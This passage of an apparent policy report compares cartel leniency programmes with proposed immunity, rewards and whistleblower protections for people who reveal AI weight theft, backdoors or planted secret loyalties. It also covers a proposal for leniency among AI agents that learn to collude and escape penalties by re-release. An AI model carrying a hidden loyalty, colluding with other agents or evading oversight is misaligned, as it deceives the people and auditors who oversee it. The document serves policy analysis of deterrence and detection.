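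The model covers many industries in which cartels form, collapse or get caught. A cartel in which nobody confesses is punished only if the authority hears about it, decides to investigate and wins the case, so the chance of punishment is the product of the chances of each step. Suppose the authority hears about 20 per cent of these cartels, investigates 50 per cent of those and wins 80 per cent of the cases it investigates. The chance of punishment is then 8 per cent. If leniency cases occupy so many staff that the authority investigates only 25 per cent of the other cartels it hears about and wins 60 per cent of those cases, the chance drops to 3 per cent.

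This weakens leniency too, since companies confess partly for fear of getting caught. In the example of Ash and Birch, if the chance of punishment is 8 per cent, each will report when it sees at least about a one-in-eight risk of betrayal. If the chance of punishment falls to 3 per cent, each will report only when it sees a risk of at least about one in five.

The effect of leniency varies between industries. Members of an unstable cartel mainly fear that a partner will report first, so leniency ends the cartel sooner or stops it from forming. Members of a stable cartel trust one another and mainly fear the authority. If the authority is busy with confessions from weaker cartels, stable ones can last longer than they would without a leniency programme.

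Leniency is sure to reduce the total number of cartels if leniency cases need few staff, or if enforcement was very weak to begin with. It can increase the number if leniency cases take as much work as others and penalties are low. In the paper's earlier version, the authority pursued its officials' career interests, which might have explained the increase. The 2012 version shows that leniency can increase the number of cartels even when the authority chooses its caseload to minimize them.

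The model also gives a strong reason not to judge a programme by its number of applications. A programme could receive none because it deterred so many cartels, or receive many while cartels became more common. The number of cases an authority finds on its own after leniency begins, and the share of them it wins, would be more informative.

### Why applications fell

From 2015 to 2021, leniency applications fell by 58 per cent across OECD countries and by 65 per cent across all 51 jurisdictions that supplied complete data. The decline was similar in Europe (60 per cent), the Asia-Pacific region (65 per cent) and Latin America and the Caribbean (66 per cent). Newer OECD figures run to 2024 but exclude the United States. The last column of the table below compounds the yearly changes.

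| Year | Change from the year before | Level (2015 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −17% | 83 |
| 2017 | −10% | 75 |
| 2018 | +5% | 78 |
| 2019 | −14% | 67 |
| 2020 | −46% | 36 |
| 2021 | +12% | 41 |
| 2022 | +23% | 50 |
| 2023 | +58% | 79 |
| 2024 | −20% | 63 |

The pandemic explains much of the drop in leniency applications in 2020. Authorities carried out 64 per cent fewer surprise inspections that year, so companies had less to fear from staying silent. But applications were already down a third by 2019, and Lapenta puts the fall by then at 42 per cent for a different group of countries.

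Lapenta is skeptical of the optimistic explanation that leniency had worked and there were fewer cartels left to report. Some European and American studies suggest that the share of cartels that go undetected is high and has changed little for decades, though these studies rest on strong assumptions.

Harrington and Chang's argument suggests a less comforting explanation. By the time applications fell, some authorities were relying on them heavily. Lapenta cites a review of the Commission's cartel decisions from 2006 to 2017, which found that all but two investigations had started with an immunity applicant. Spain relied less on leniency, which was the basis for 36 of its 86 cartel decisions from 2010 to 2022. If companies noticed that the Commission rarely found a cartel without an applicant's help, cartel members who trusted one another had little reason to confess.

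Applying for leniency had also become more work. A company may have to reconstruct meetings from years earlier, interview people who have left, and repeat the work for authorities in several countries. When the French competition authority asked about this in 2014, 22 per cent of lawyers and 10 per cent of businesses complained about the paperwork and costs. Both groups ranked the administrative burden as the main reason for not coming forward.

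### The dispute over damages claims

Customers can sue a cartel member for what the cartel overcharged them, even if the company has immunity from fines. Leniency applicants are the easiest members to sue because they have admitted the offence and seldom appeal, so the decisions against them become final while the other members are still in court. The EU made these claims easier to bring in the years when leniency applications were falling, and many lawyers blame the claims for the decline.

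The example of Ash and Birch shows why damages could matter so much. Suppose each company would have to pay customers €20 million if anyone exposed the cartel. Ash would then lose €20 million even if it reported first and paid no fine. It would report only if it saw at least a 32 per cent chance that Birch would report, up from 9 per cent without damages.

The evidence from actual cases is less clear. Lapenta looked at nine European countries that had recently introduced the new damages rules and had received many leniency applications. Most saw fewer applications afterwards, but in some the decline had started earlier, and in others applications later recovered. Applications also fell in the United States, where the rules had not changed. In a 2021 experiment by Olivia Bodnar and colleagues, groups of three sellers decided whether to fix prices and whether to report the cartel. Allowing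 damages claims led to noticeably fewer reports, though the drop was not statistically significant, and to more stable cartels.

Damages claims can also encourage reporting if customers sue before any authority has acted, because such lawsuits make a cartel more likely to be exposed and so give companies more reason to confess. In a model Lai published in 2021, damages could either increase or reduce the use of leniency overall when the law equally encourages lawsuits before and after an authority's decision. Most claims in Europe come after a decision, so the dominant view, according to Lapenta, is that damages discourage leniency applications. The balance of the evidence supports that view.

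Legislators have tried to limit the problem. A 2004 US law lets a successful applicant pay only the actual damage from its own sales, while its partners can still owe three times the damage and can be made to cover one another's share. In the EU, an applicant is liable mainly to its own direct and indirect customers, and pays others only if its partners cannot. In 2020, Paolo Buccirossi, Catarina Marvão and Giancarlo Spagnolo proposed exempting the applicant from all damages and making the other members pay the full amount.

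The proposal would make damages a reason to report. If Ash would pay nothing for reporting first, but would owe €40 million in damages on top of its fine if another member did so, a 4 per cent chance of that would be enough to make it confess. But customers might not get all their money back if the remaining members went bankrupt.

### The recovery in Europe

The OECD (2025) reports that authorities received 383 leniency applications in 2023, the most since 2016. The European Commission says its own programme has also recovered. In an interview summarised in Freshfields' *European Commission Says Leniency Returns*, Maria Jaspers, the Commission's director for cartels, attributed the recovery partly to easier procedures. A company's lawyers can now ask a leniency officer, without naming the client, whether immunity is still available, and they can file online at any time. In October 2022 the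 Commission also published answers to common questions about what applicants must do and what they get.

Jaspers gave equal weight to the Commission's own efforts to detect cartels. About half of its current cartel investigations began without a leniency application. Staff analyse public data, including what executives tell investors on earnings calls, and people can send anonymous tips. The Commission intends to keep that share at roughly half so that companies don't wait to see whether they get caught before applying. Freshfields, a law firm that advises such companies, doubts that the procedural changes alone could have produced the recovery. Its lawyers think that experienced counsel learned little from the published answers and that damages claims remain a serious deterrent to applying.

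A case from November 2026 illustrates how the threat of detection can prompt firms to apply for leniency. EUbusiness' *EU fines international fragrance cartel €471.9m for breaching antitrust rules* (2026) reports that the Commission fined the three largest fragrance producers, Firmenich, Givaudan and IFF, a total of €471.9 million for exchanging information on prices and costs. None of the three applied for leniency during the cartel's four years, but all three applied after inspectors arrived in March 2023. Their applications helped the Commission prove a case that it had opened on its own initiative, without a leniency application.

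Leniency applications still lead to some cartel decisions. A&O Shearman's *Strengthening investigative powers signifies a continued appetite for enforcement* reports that two of the European Commission's three cartel decisions in 2025, and all three of Britain's, began with an application. The company that reported a cartel in car batteries reportedly avoided a fine of $1.13 billion. However, decisions come years after applications, so these cases are poor evidence of a recent recovery. The 20 per cent fall in applications worldwide in 2024 is another reason for caution, although the Commission's own trend may differ.

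### What success depended on

Lapenta cites six conditions that other researchers drew up for a successful leniency programme: clear rules, commitment on both sides, a credible threat of detection, confidentiality, coordination between authorities, and a favourable legal and business culture. The evidence for these conditions is uneven.

The evidence is strongest for clear rules and commitment. The United States and the EU each replaced a discretionary policy with a nearly automatic one, and applications rose about tenfold in both. Some lawyers argue for leaving a little uncertainty, because a company that can't calculate its discount in advance will hand over more evidence to be safe. That may be sensible for later applicants, whose discount depends on what they add. But experience with the 1978 US and 1996 EU policies suggests that uncertainty strongly deters companies from applying first.

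Theory and the Commission's experience both support the need for a credible threat of detection, which usually takes time to build. Lapenta found that authorities tended to start receiving applications only when they were more than 12 to 14 years old. Programmes received the most applications between 12 and 24 years after their introduction. Of 13 Latin American and Caribbean jurisdictions with a programme, only three received at least one application every year from 2015 to 2021. A new authority with no record of catching anyone should therefore expect few confessions at first, however generous its terms.

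Penalties must be heavy enough to make immunity valuable, but whether they should include prison is less certain. Glad argued in *Acting Deputy Assistant Attorney General Daniel Glad Delivers Keynote* (March 2026) that prison changes behaviour in a way that fines do not, and US leniency applications rose sharply in the 1990s as criminal enforcement intensified. But Australia received fewer applications in the four years after it introduced prison sentences for cartels in 2009, and lawyers in a British study worried that the criminal offence was discouraging companies from applying. Managers who could go to prison may guard against betrayal more carefully, and if immunity from prosecution covers only the first company to apply, employees of the second may refuse to cooperate. Many managers and employees may not know about the risk. In one survey, a significant proportion of Australian business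 people knew very little about the possibility of prison.

Confidentiality mainly protects applicants from lawsuits. A leniency statement may contain a company's pricing strategy and internal discussions as well as its confession, and claimants want all of it. EU law bars courts from ordering disclosure of these statements in damages cases, but some other countries let claimants read the authority's whole file. Even in the EU, the Commission's published decision can reveal a lot, and information usually loses its protection as a business secret before the deadline for claims.

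Coordination remains the least developed of the six. Immunity from one authority does not bind another, so a company in an international cartel often has to apply to several authorities at nearly the same time. Freshfields notes that even within the EU, no single application covers every authority. A company that applied first in Brussels but second in Washington could avoid the European fine and still be prosecuted in the United States, with evidence that others provided because of its confession.

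## Immunity and rewards for people who took part in an attack

One prosecutor's promise of leniency may not bind another, which is a problem for an engineer who helped steal a model's weights, as it is for a company in an international cartel. No government seems to have published a leniency programme for AI compromises. But several US prosecutors' offices offer immunity to individuals who confess to business crimes, and one of them covers San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

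### What prosecutors already promise

Under its *NDCA Whistleblower Pilot Program* (2024), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California can sign a non-prosecution agreement with someone who took part in fraud, intellectual property theft or certain other offences, promising not to charge them in return for their cooperation. The person must come forward before the Justice Department knows about the offence, disclose every crime they have committed or know of, give up the proceeds, and help prosecute someone at least as culpable. Chief executives and chief financial officers cannot apply.

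Two of the policy's terms would deter many people who could reveal an AI compromise. It excludes any offence "implicating national security or foreign affairs", which surely includes stealing a frontier model for a foreign state, and it gives prosecutors sole discretion to decide whether someone has met the conditions. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California adds that the policy creates no enforceable rights and does not apply in other districts. In the earlier example, a 5 per cent chance of a broken promise was enough to keep an accomplice to weight theft silent.

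The policy of the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (2025) also covers intellectual property theft. Gershel, a defence lawyer, notes in *Whistleblower Programs* (2026) that an employee loses the chance of immunity under the policy if the company reports first. A guilty employee therefore has a reason not to tell the company, even when only the company's engineers could withdraw a tampered model.

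A participant can occasionally get money as well. The Department of Justice (2024) refuses whistleblower awards to anyone who meaningfully took part in the crime, but makes an exception for people "plainly among the least culpable", who can receive both an award and a non-prosecution agreement. It can pay an award only if the government confiscates more than $1 million, which may never happen if the weights are in another country. The original list of eligible subjects did not include theft of trade secrets.

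### How many people have to keep the secret

Suppose ten people took part in a compromise, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of confessing in any year. The chance that all ten stay silent for a year is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, so the chance that at least one confesses is about 40 per cent. For a group of three, that chance is 14 per cent. Over three years, the chance for the group of ten rises to 79 per cent.

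Real participants are unlikely to decide independently. They hear the same news about who got caught, they may share a lawyer, and the organiser probably chose them all for their loyalty. Suppose that in one group out of ten everybody is disaffected and has a 50 per cent chance of confessing, while nobody in the other nine groups would ever confess. Each person's average chance of confessing is still 5 per cent, but the chance that any one group produces a confession falls from 40 per cent to about 10 per cent. Waiting doesn't help much, because the groups still silent after a year are nearly all loyal. A published leniency offer is meant to make participants fear betrayal, and that fear can raise the chance of a confession.

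Only people who know about a compromise can confess to it, and tampering may need very few people. Pliny the Liberator, working alone, put a backdoor into DeepSeek's model. The number of people who could confess may therefore be much smaller than the number who worked on a model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google DeepMind's first Gemini models. Baker and colleagues also expect automation to reduce the number of people AI development requires. An organiser who can give the work to AI agents has fewer colleagues who might confess.

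### Four conspiracies

Leniency for cartels depends on several people knowing about the offence, a sanction they fear, and an authority that can lift that sanction. AI compromises meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Who is behind the compromise | Several people who know? | A credible sanction? | An authority able to promise immunity? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff planting a secret loyalty for an executive | Yes, though perhaps only a handful | Doubtful, because the law is untested | Yes |
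| A contractor working for a foreign service | Only the contractor, outside that service | Yes | Yes, but the California offer excludes the offence |
| A criminal group with hired affiliates | Yes | Only where police will make an arrest | For its own charges only |
| A state hacking unit | Yes | Not at home | No |

The secret loyalty is the most like a cartel, because it might involve several people who could each give evidence against the others. The executive might need one person to write the training data, another to get it into a training run and a third to keep auditors away from it. If the executive runs the company, the California terms would exclude the executive but cover the staff. That removes some of the pressure on the staff to confess, since they need not fear that their boss will confess first. But the executive has the most to gain from silence anyway, and it would be very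 hard to defend giving immunity to the person the model was meant to serve.

The threat of punishment for planting a concealed loyalty in a model is weak. Prosecutors might allege fraud if the company had told customers that the model was neutral, but an engineer who believes the work was legal has no reason to seek immunity. A law against planting concealed loyalties would therefore encourage more confessions than better leniency terms would.

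A contractor working for a foreign government has no partner who might confess to prosecutors first. US law allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government, but the contractor will fear that sentence only if someone is likely to detect the theft. Peter Williams, who sold Trenchant's exploits to a Russian broker, would probably have failed the California test for two reasons, because he ran the company and because his offence affected national security. He could have asked for a discretionary deal, but few companies applied for leniency under the 1978 US cartel policy, which was also discretionary.

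Excluding this case looks like a mistake. A contractor who confesses early can tell the developer exactly which files were stolen, and might keep delivering files to the foreign service under the FBI's supervision, with false files in place of real ones. The pressure to confess first, which this case seemed to lack, could come from the risk that an officer of the foreign service will sell the contractor's name to the United States.

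Ransomware gangs, which lock victims' files and demand payment, often hire affiliates to carry out attacks for a share of the ransom. A gang that stole model weights to extort a developer might well do the same. Affiliates can move between gangs. *Ukrainian ransomware hacker sentenced, $11 million reward offered for co-conspirator* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a 70-month sentence for a man who took part in attacks by both the Nefilim and Hive gangs. Affiliates probably feel little loyalty to a gang, but one who stays in Russia has little to fear from an American prosecutor, and so little use for immunity.

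A state hacker's government employs them to break into American AI developers and would treat revealing the operation as a crime. Immunity from US charges gives such a person little except freedom to travel, so the United States would have to pay for something closer to a defection. People at the edge of the operation may be easier to reach. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that Chinese intelligence could get its insiders at Western companies to insert a backdoor's trigger phrase into their employers' files. Those insiders live where Western prosecutors can charge them or offer them immunity, and each would know the phrase, even if nobody had told them what it did.

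### Rewards for informants in hostile groups

The US State Department already offers rewards for information on hackers. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. State Department combats cybercrime with million-dollar reward offers*, the department offered up to $10 million for information on the leaders of the ALPHV/BlackCat ransomware gang and up to $5 million for information on anyone else who took part, under a legal limit of $25 million. It made a similar offer for information on the Hive gang. *US offers $10 million for info on Iranian allegedly behind cyberattacks* (Greig, 2026) describes a reward for information on the whereabouts of Amir Yaryab, the alleged head of an Iranian military hacking command.

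The Yaryab reward comes from Rewards for Justice, a State Department programme that began in 1984 with a focus on terrorism. The Jerusalem Post's *US offers reward of up to $20 million for information on Iran* reports that by November 2026 the programme had paid over $250 million to more than 125 people, or roughly $2 million each. VOA reported totals of over $200 million and more than 100 people in 2021, when the programme added rewards for state-backed hacking. It has therefore paid roughly $50 million to about 25 people since then, across all subjects.

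Nobody outside government can tell how much of that went to people who informed on hackers. An FBI official said in 2022 that the cyber rewards had "borne fruit", but IT Brew's *FBI says bounty payments for hackers are paying off* (2022) notes that the State Department refuses to comment on whether it has made any particular payment. The law, reproduced in OpenJurist's *22 USC 2708*, requires a report to Congress within 30 days of each payment, but lets the department classify the report. This secrecy protects informants, but it also leaves a hacker who is thinking of coming forward with no proof that anyone like them has ever been paid.

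The takedown of the Hive ransomware gang is weak evidence for rewards, because the FBI got into the gang's network without one. CBS News' *Feds offer up to $10 million reward for info on Hive ransomware* quotes the State Department as saying that agents gained access in July 2022 and gave victims the keys to unlock their files, which saved them up to $130 million in ransoms. The government offered the rewards later, to find the people responsible.

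Rewards have a longer record in drug trafficking. The State Department (2023) credits its narcotics rewards with bringing 73 major traffickers to justice. It paid more than $130 million to 129 people, or about $1.8 million per trafficker. BloombergQuint's *America’s Multimillion-Dollar Bounty Program Just for Drug Lords* reports that traffickers were increasingly betraying their bosses for money, so large rewards do reach participants. The department's figures don't show how many of the 73 would have been caught anyway, and a trafficker's subordinates may find it easier to reach American agents than a hacker in Tehran would.

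Most of the hacking rewards are for finding people. An AI developer would be more urgently interested in what the attackers took or changed, and the reward offer on Iran's nuclear programme is a better template for that. It pays up to $20 million for information on facilities, equipment and staff, accepts tips through encrypted channels, and may include relocation for the source and their family. A standing offer for evidence of who holds a stolen frontier model could use the same terms.

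Relocating informants to the United States depends on scarce visas. US immigration law allows up to 200 S visas a year for informants on criminal organisations and 50 for informants on terrorism, and only a law enforcement agency can request one. A member of a state hacking unit fits the larger category only if officials treat the unit as a criminal organisation. The US witness protection programme can provide a new identity, but it is mainly for people who will testify in court, and a source inside a hostile service may never testify. An AI programme would need its own small allocation of visas, agreed in advance, because an informant cannot safely wait at home while agencies debate eligibility.

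### Reporting across borders under an AI agreement

These rewards encourage people to inform on a government without its consent. If countries signed an agreement limiting AI development, each could instead agree to let its own workers report breaches. Baker and colleagues treat such reporting as one of six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, along with interviews, intelligence work and three kinds of AI chip monitoring.

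The main difficulty is getting a message out of a country that is cheating. Encrypted messaging does not protect an employee whose computer is compromised or whose screen is on camera. Baker and colleagues propose that the inspecting side secure a building near the developer's offices and that the developer regularly send its relevant employees there. If all visits are the same length, nobody watching can tell which employee reported something.

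Many employees would not know that a breach had occurred. During a visit, employees could therefore read what the developer had declared about their own work and say whether it was true, using a computer whose screen neither side's representatives could see. Both sides would agree beforehand on what the inspectors may ask, to keep visits from being used for industrial spying. Baker and colleagues also suggest asylum and financial rewards, with the rewards paid only after independent confirmation.

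They call the approach simple and ready to use, but are unsure how well it would work, because a government could confine the breach to a small, loyal and closely watched group. Some breaches need rare skills, which limits a government's ability to choose accomplices for their loyalty. To defeat monitoring devices built into chips, for example, a government would probably need hardware security specialists. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, few enough for inspectors to meet most of the leading ones.

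The agreement would cover large-scale development and use of AI, and its inspections would be unlikely to include hacking units. It could still expose a theft indirectly, because a state that ran a stolen model on thousands of chips would need data-centre staff, and some of them might notice that the work did not match what the state had declared.

### Draft terms for a leniency offer

A US offer for AI compromises might read as follows.

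1. The offer covers theft of a frontier developer's model weights, unauthorised changes to a model or its training data, planting a secret loyalty, and concealing any of these. It applies even if a foreign government is involved.
2. The first participant to report a compromise will not face federal prosecution for it. Later participants may receive shorter sentences, depending on what they add.
3. The offer stays open during an investigation until investigators have identified the applicant as a suspect.
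4. A lawyer may hold a client's place for seven days without naming the client. A participant who tells the developer first keeps that date by reporting to the authority within seven days.
5. The applicant must disclose everything they know. For stolen weights, this includes every copy, the recipients, the accounts used and the route out of the developer's network. For tampering, it includes any trigger, the principal's name, the planted data, and the dates and training runs affected.
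6. The applicant must help the developer's engineers to reproduce the compromise and test the repair, under supervision, for up to two years.
7. The applicant gives up all payment for the compromise. Developers that join the programme agree not to claim further damages.
8. The offer excludes anyone who commissioned the compromise or was to control the altered model, anyone who forced others to take part, anyone who used the model to kill or seriously injure people, and anyone who has already had immunity under the programme.
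9. The promise is a signed contract that binds all federal prosecutors and that courts can enforce. An applicant who lies or withholds evidence loses its protection.

The third term differs from the California policy, which is unavailable once the Justice Department knows of the offence. A developer may know that its weights have been stolen without knowing who has them, and a confession at that point could still save months. The seven-day period is short because someone may be using the stolen model in the meantime.

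The planted data matters because Lamerton and Roger found that auditors who have only the principal's name usually miss a secret loyalty. Engineers could use the planted examples to search for similar text in other training sets. They would need to confirm the confession before acting on it, since a false one could persuade a developer to withdraw a sound model.

The damages term will be the hardest for developers to accept. *Criminal Division's Voluntary Self-Disclosures Pilot Program for Individuals* (Argentieri) explains that participants who confess to the Justice Department's Criminal Division must compensate their victims. Few people could pay for a stolen frontier model. An engineer who expects to avoid prison but go bankrupt by confessing may prefer to say nothing, much as damages claims seem to discourage cartel members from confessing.

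### Objections

The offer rewards wrongdoing. An engineer who spent months planting a secret loyalty could go free, while a colleague who refused to help and resigned got nothing. But without the offer, quite possibly nobody would learn of the loyalty or be punished for it. The unfairness would be worse if the engineer also got a large payment, so in domestic cases the government should pay only minor participants, as the Justice Department does. It can reasonably pay more to a member of a foreign gang, who has less use for immunity.

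Immunity could also encourage people to join an attack, because they would know they can confess if it goes badly. The government can make this less appealing by giving immunity only to the first participant to report and by taking away the proceeds, since another participant could report first. Cash rewards are more dangerous, because one person could plant a backdoor anonymously and a friend could pretend to discover it and collect the reward. Beri and Baker advise keeping the reward below the penalty, but this prevents the scheme only if somebody is punished, so the government should pay in full only once investigators have identified who planted the backdoor.

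An American promise of immunity cannot stop another country from prosecuting. An employee in London who confessed to the FBI could still face charges in Britain, based partly on that confession. Allied governments could adopt the same terms and treat an application to one as an application to all, although even the EU has not managed this in cartel cases. Until they do, the US authority should promise not to share a confession with any government that has not granted the same immunity. A rival state would never join, so the only useful promise to people within its reach is to relocate them.

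### Leniency among AI agents

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) proposes offering leniency to AI agents themselves. It considers agents that trade or work together on a shared platform and might learn to collude. The first agent to break away and hand over its logs would escape penalties and keep its earnings, and later ones would receive less leniency. The platform could also run dedicated whistleblower agents. Penalties can influence software that learns from rewards. In a simulation the paper cites, pricing agents colluded less as the penalty rose, and hardly at all once it was large. But a developer can escape a penalty by copying the punished agent, changing it slightly and releasing it under a new name at almost no cost. An agent whose successor starts with a clean record gains little from immunity. Investigators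 may also struggle to tell which agent started the collusion, or whether the agents were just cooperating usefully.

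## Protecting employees who report

Innocent employees don't need immunity, but they could still lose their job for reporting, along with the chance of another one in a small industry and, at an AI company, a great deal of stock. Anti-retaliation protection, a legal bar on punishing someone for reporting, is meant to reduce that loss. In the earlier example of an employee who suspects a colleague of copying model weights, halving the loss from retaliation encouraged disclosure more than doubling the chance of a reward. How much a law reduces the loss depends on details that few employees will have read before they need them.

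### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, people who left OpenAI risked losing much of what they had earned there. Many of them earned more from profit participation units, a form of equity, than from their salaries, and could sell the units only when the company arranged a sale. According to a comment in the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, employees agreed when they joined to sign a general release, a waiver of legal claims, within 60 days of leaving. If they didn't sign, the company would cancel their units. The exit papers also contained a lifelong promise not to criticise OpenAI.

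Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI that year, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The agreement went further than confidentiality because it covered criticism based entirely on public facts.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven of them had worked at OpenAI, according to VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for 'right to warn'*. They complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower law was little help because it protects reports of lawbreaking, while many of the risks they feared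 involved nothing illegal.

"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence" asked companies to drop non-disparagement agreements, to tolerate open criticism, to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body, and not to punish employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The last request is the hardest to accept because the employee decides when the other channels have failed. Publicly announcing that a developer's weights are badly guarded might also attract a thief. An employee with a safe way to tell the authorities would have less reason to publish.

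Reporting inside the company can be risky too. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, gave his account that June, and thezvi discussed it in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said he had received a formal warning for sending board members a memo that said OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign agents from stealing its weights or research secrets. OpenAI said it dismissed him for a leak, after he had shown a planning document to three outside researchers. It denied that his security concerns had led to his departure.

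### The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

A similar dispute followed in October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and described a pattern of misconduct (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that at least some of the information was about the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

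Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the non-profit that helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that the company said it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and on an agreement between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing its intellectual property.

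OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni write that she had permission to use the account for recruiting, and that when she no longer needed access she asked the IT department to remove it, but it failed to do so. They write that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

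The letter also says that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and checked with his managers. It says that OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while Korbak was working on it, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.

OpenAI replied that it had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it does not dismiss employees for raising concerns (KSL's *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026)). It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It did not publish its evidence. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, notes that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face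 incident. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he heard, and outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

### Leaking and protected disclosure

Congressman Greg Casar wrote that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. Whether the law protects an employee as a whistleblower depends less on how important the information was than on who received it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group. He explains that existing law protects Californian whistleblowers who go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not those who go to the press or private organisations. He thinks it probably shouldn't protect disclosures to outside safety groups.

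A disclosure that an employer has authorised is not a leak, but whistleblower law doesn't necessarily protect it. Korbak's messages to METR may have been part of his job. If OpenAI later decided that some of them went too far, he would have had to rely on whatever permission he could prove. Wang says her case involved no disclosure outside the company. The publicly known facts don't show that any of the three made the kind of report Bullock describes.

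They might have a better claim if OpenAI fired them for warning their managers of a serious danger. Balesni has said he believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Under California's frontier AI law, SB 53, an employee need only show that a protected report was a contributing factor in the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. A real breach of an information rule would help it prove that, so an employee who plans to report a danger should be especially careful about email, downloads and outside conversations.

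If the law protected disclosing secrets to any "safety organisation", a foreign intelligence service could set one up to receive them, which is a good reason to limit the recipients. But officials may not understand what an employee shows them, while researchers at an outside evaluator such as METR probably would. Legislators could deal with both problems by approving a short list of outside evaluators as recipients and requiring them to keep the information secure.

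Without waiting for legislation, a developer can give everyone who works with outside evaluators a written statement of what they may share, and name a person to decide doubtful cases. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for such rules. They also warn that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak, which is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for dismissing them. Employees who can't tell what the three did wrong may avoid conversations that the company still wants them to have.

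Employees who report may also need protection when they share confidential evidence. A 2016 US law gives people immunity from trade-secret claims if they show confidential material to a government official or a lawyer, in confidence, solely to report a suspected violation of law. An employee would have this immunity when showing a suspicious log to a lawyer for that purpose, but not when sending it to METR or a newspaper.

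### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Fear of retaliation seems reasonable, judging by the 30 whistleblower cases Beri and Baker studied. They drew the cases at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, one from the Government Accountability Project, an American non-profit, and one from Wikipedia. They spent between 90 minutes and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. The cases run from 1978 to 2020, cover 15 industries and mostly took place in the United States.

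Between 57 and 67 per cent of these people suffered retaliation, depending on whether cases with an uncertain record are included. Employers unjustly dismissed 20 to 30 per cent, and at least four received death threats. Reporting harmed the careers of about half and helped the careers of at least 17 per cent.

Of the 30 whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied, at least 87 per cent had a moral motive, while 27 per cent had a financial one. Whistleblowers like to be thought well of, so Beri and Baker compared the whistleblowers' accounts with other people's and recorded a motive only when they were confident of it. At least a third also had a grudge, which is no reason to ignore a report. The financial figure is weak evidence of how people would respond to an award, because only four of the 30 used a legal process that could have paid them.

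Half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside the organisation, but at least 83 per cent eventually went outside it. A law that protected only reports to the government would have left many of them unprotected when they first reported. Only four sought anonymity, and two of them later lost it. Anonymity may be even harder to keep at a frontier developer, where perhaps five people could have seen a particular log entry and managers can work out who reported it.

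These were famous cases in which the report succeeded. Cases involving retaliation are more likely to become famous, so the sample probably overstates how often people who report face it. The sample also excludes everyone who kept quiet because they feared retaliation. Even if the 30 had been a random sample of all whistleblowers, sampling error alone would give the lower figure of 57 per cent a range of about 39 to 73 per cent. The study is better evidence that retaliation is a serious risk than of how large the risk is.

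### Four sets of rules

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act also imposes safety duties on frontier developers, but it has no whistleblower section, so employees there depend on section 740 of the state's general labour law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports about breaches of the Act. Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the US Senate in 2025, but it is still a bill.

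| Law | Who is covered | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk"; a violation of the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate or correct the problem | A lawsuit, with court orders against retaliation and payment of legal fees |
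| New York, section 740 | Employees, former employees and independent contractors | An employer's activity, policy or practice that breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or public body, usually after trying to tell the employer | Reinstatement, lost pay, a penalty of up to $10,000, and punitive damages for wilful retaliation |
| EU, Whistleblower Directive | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help them | A breach of the AI Act | The employer, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | Set by national law; the employer must prove it had another reason |
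| United States, AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and independent contractors, current and former | A security lapse that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI; a breach of federal law involving AI; a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, law enforcement, the attorney general, Congress, a supervisor or a colleague with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay with interest, and damages that include legal costs |

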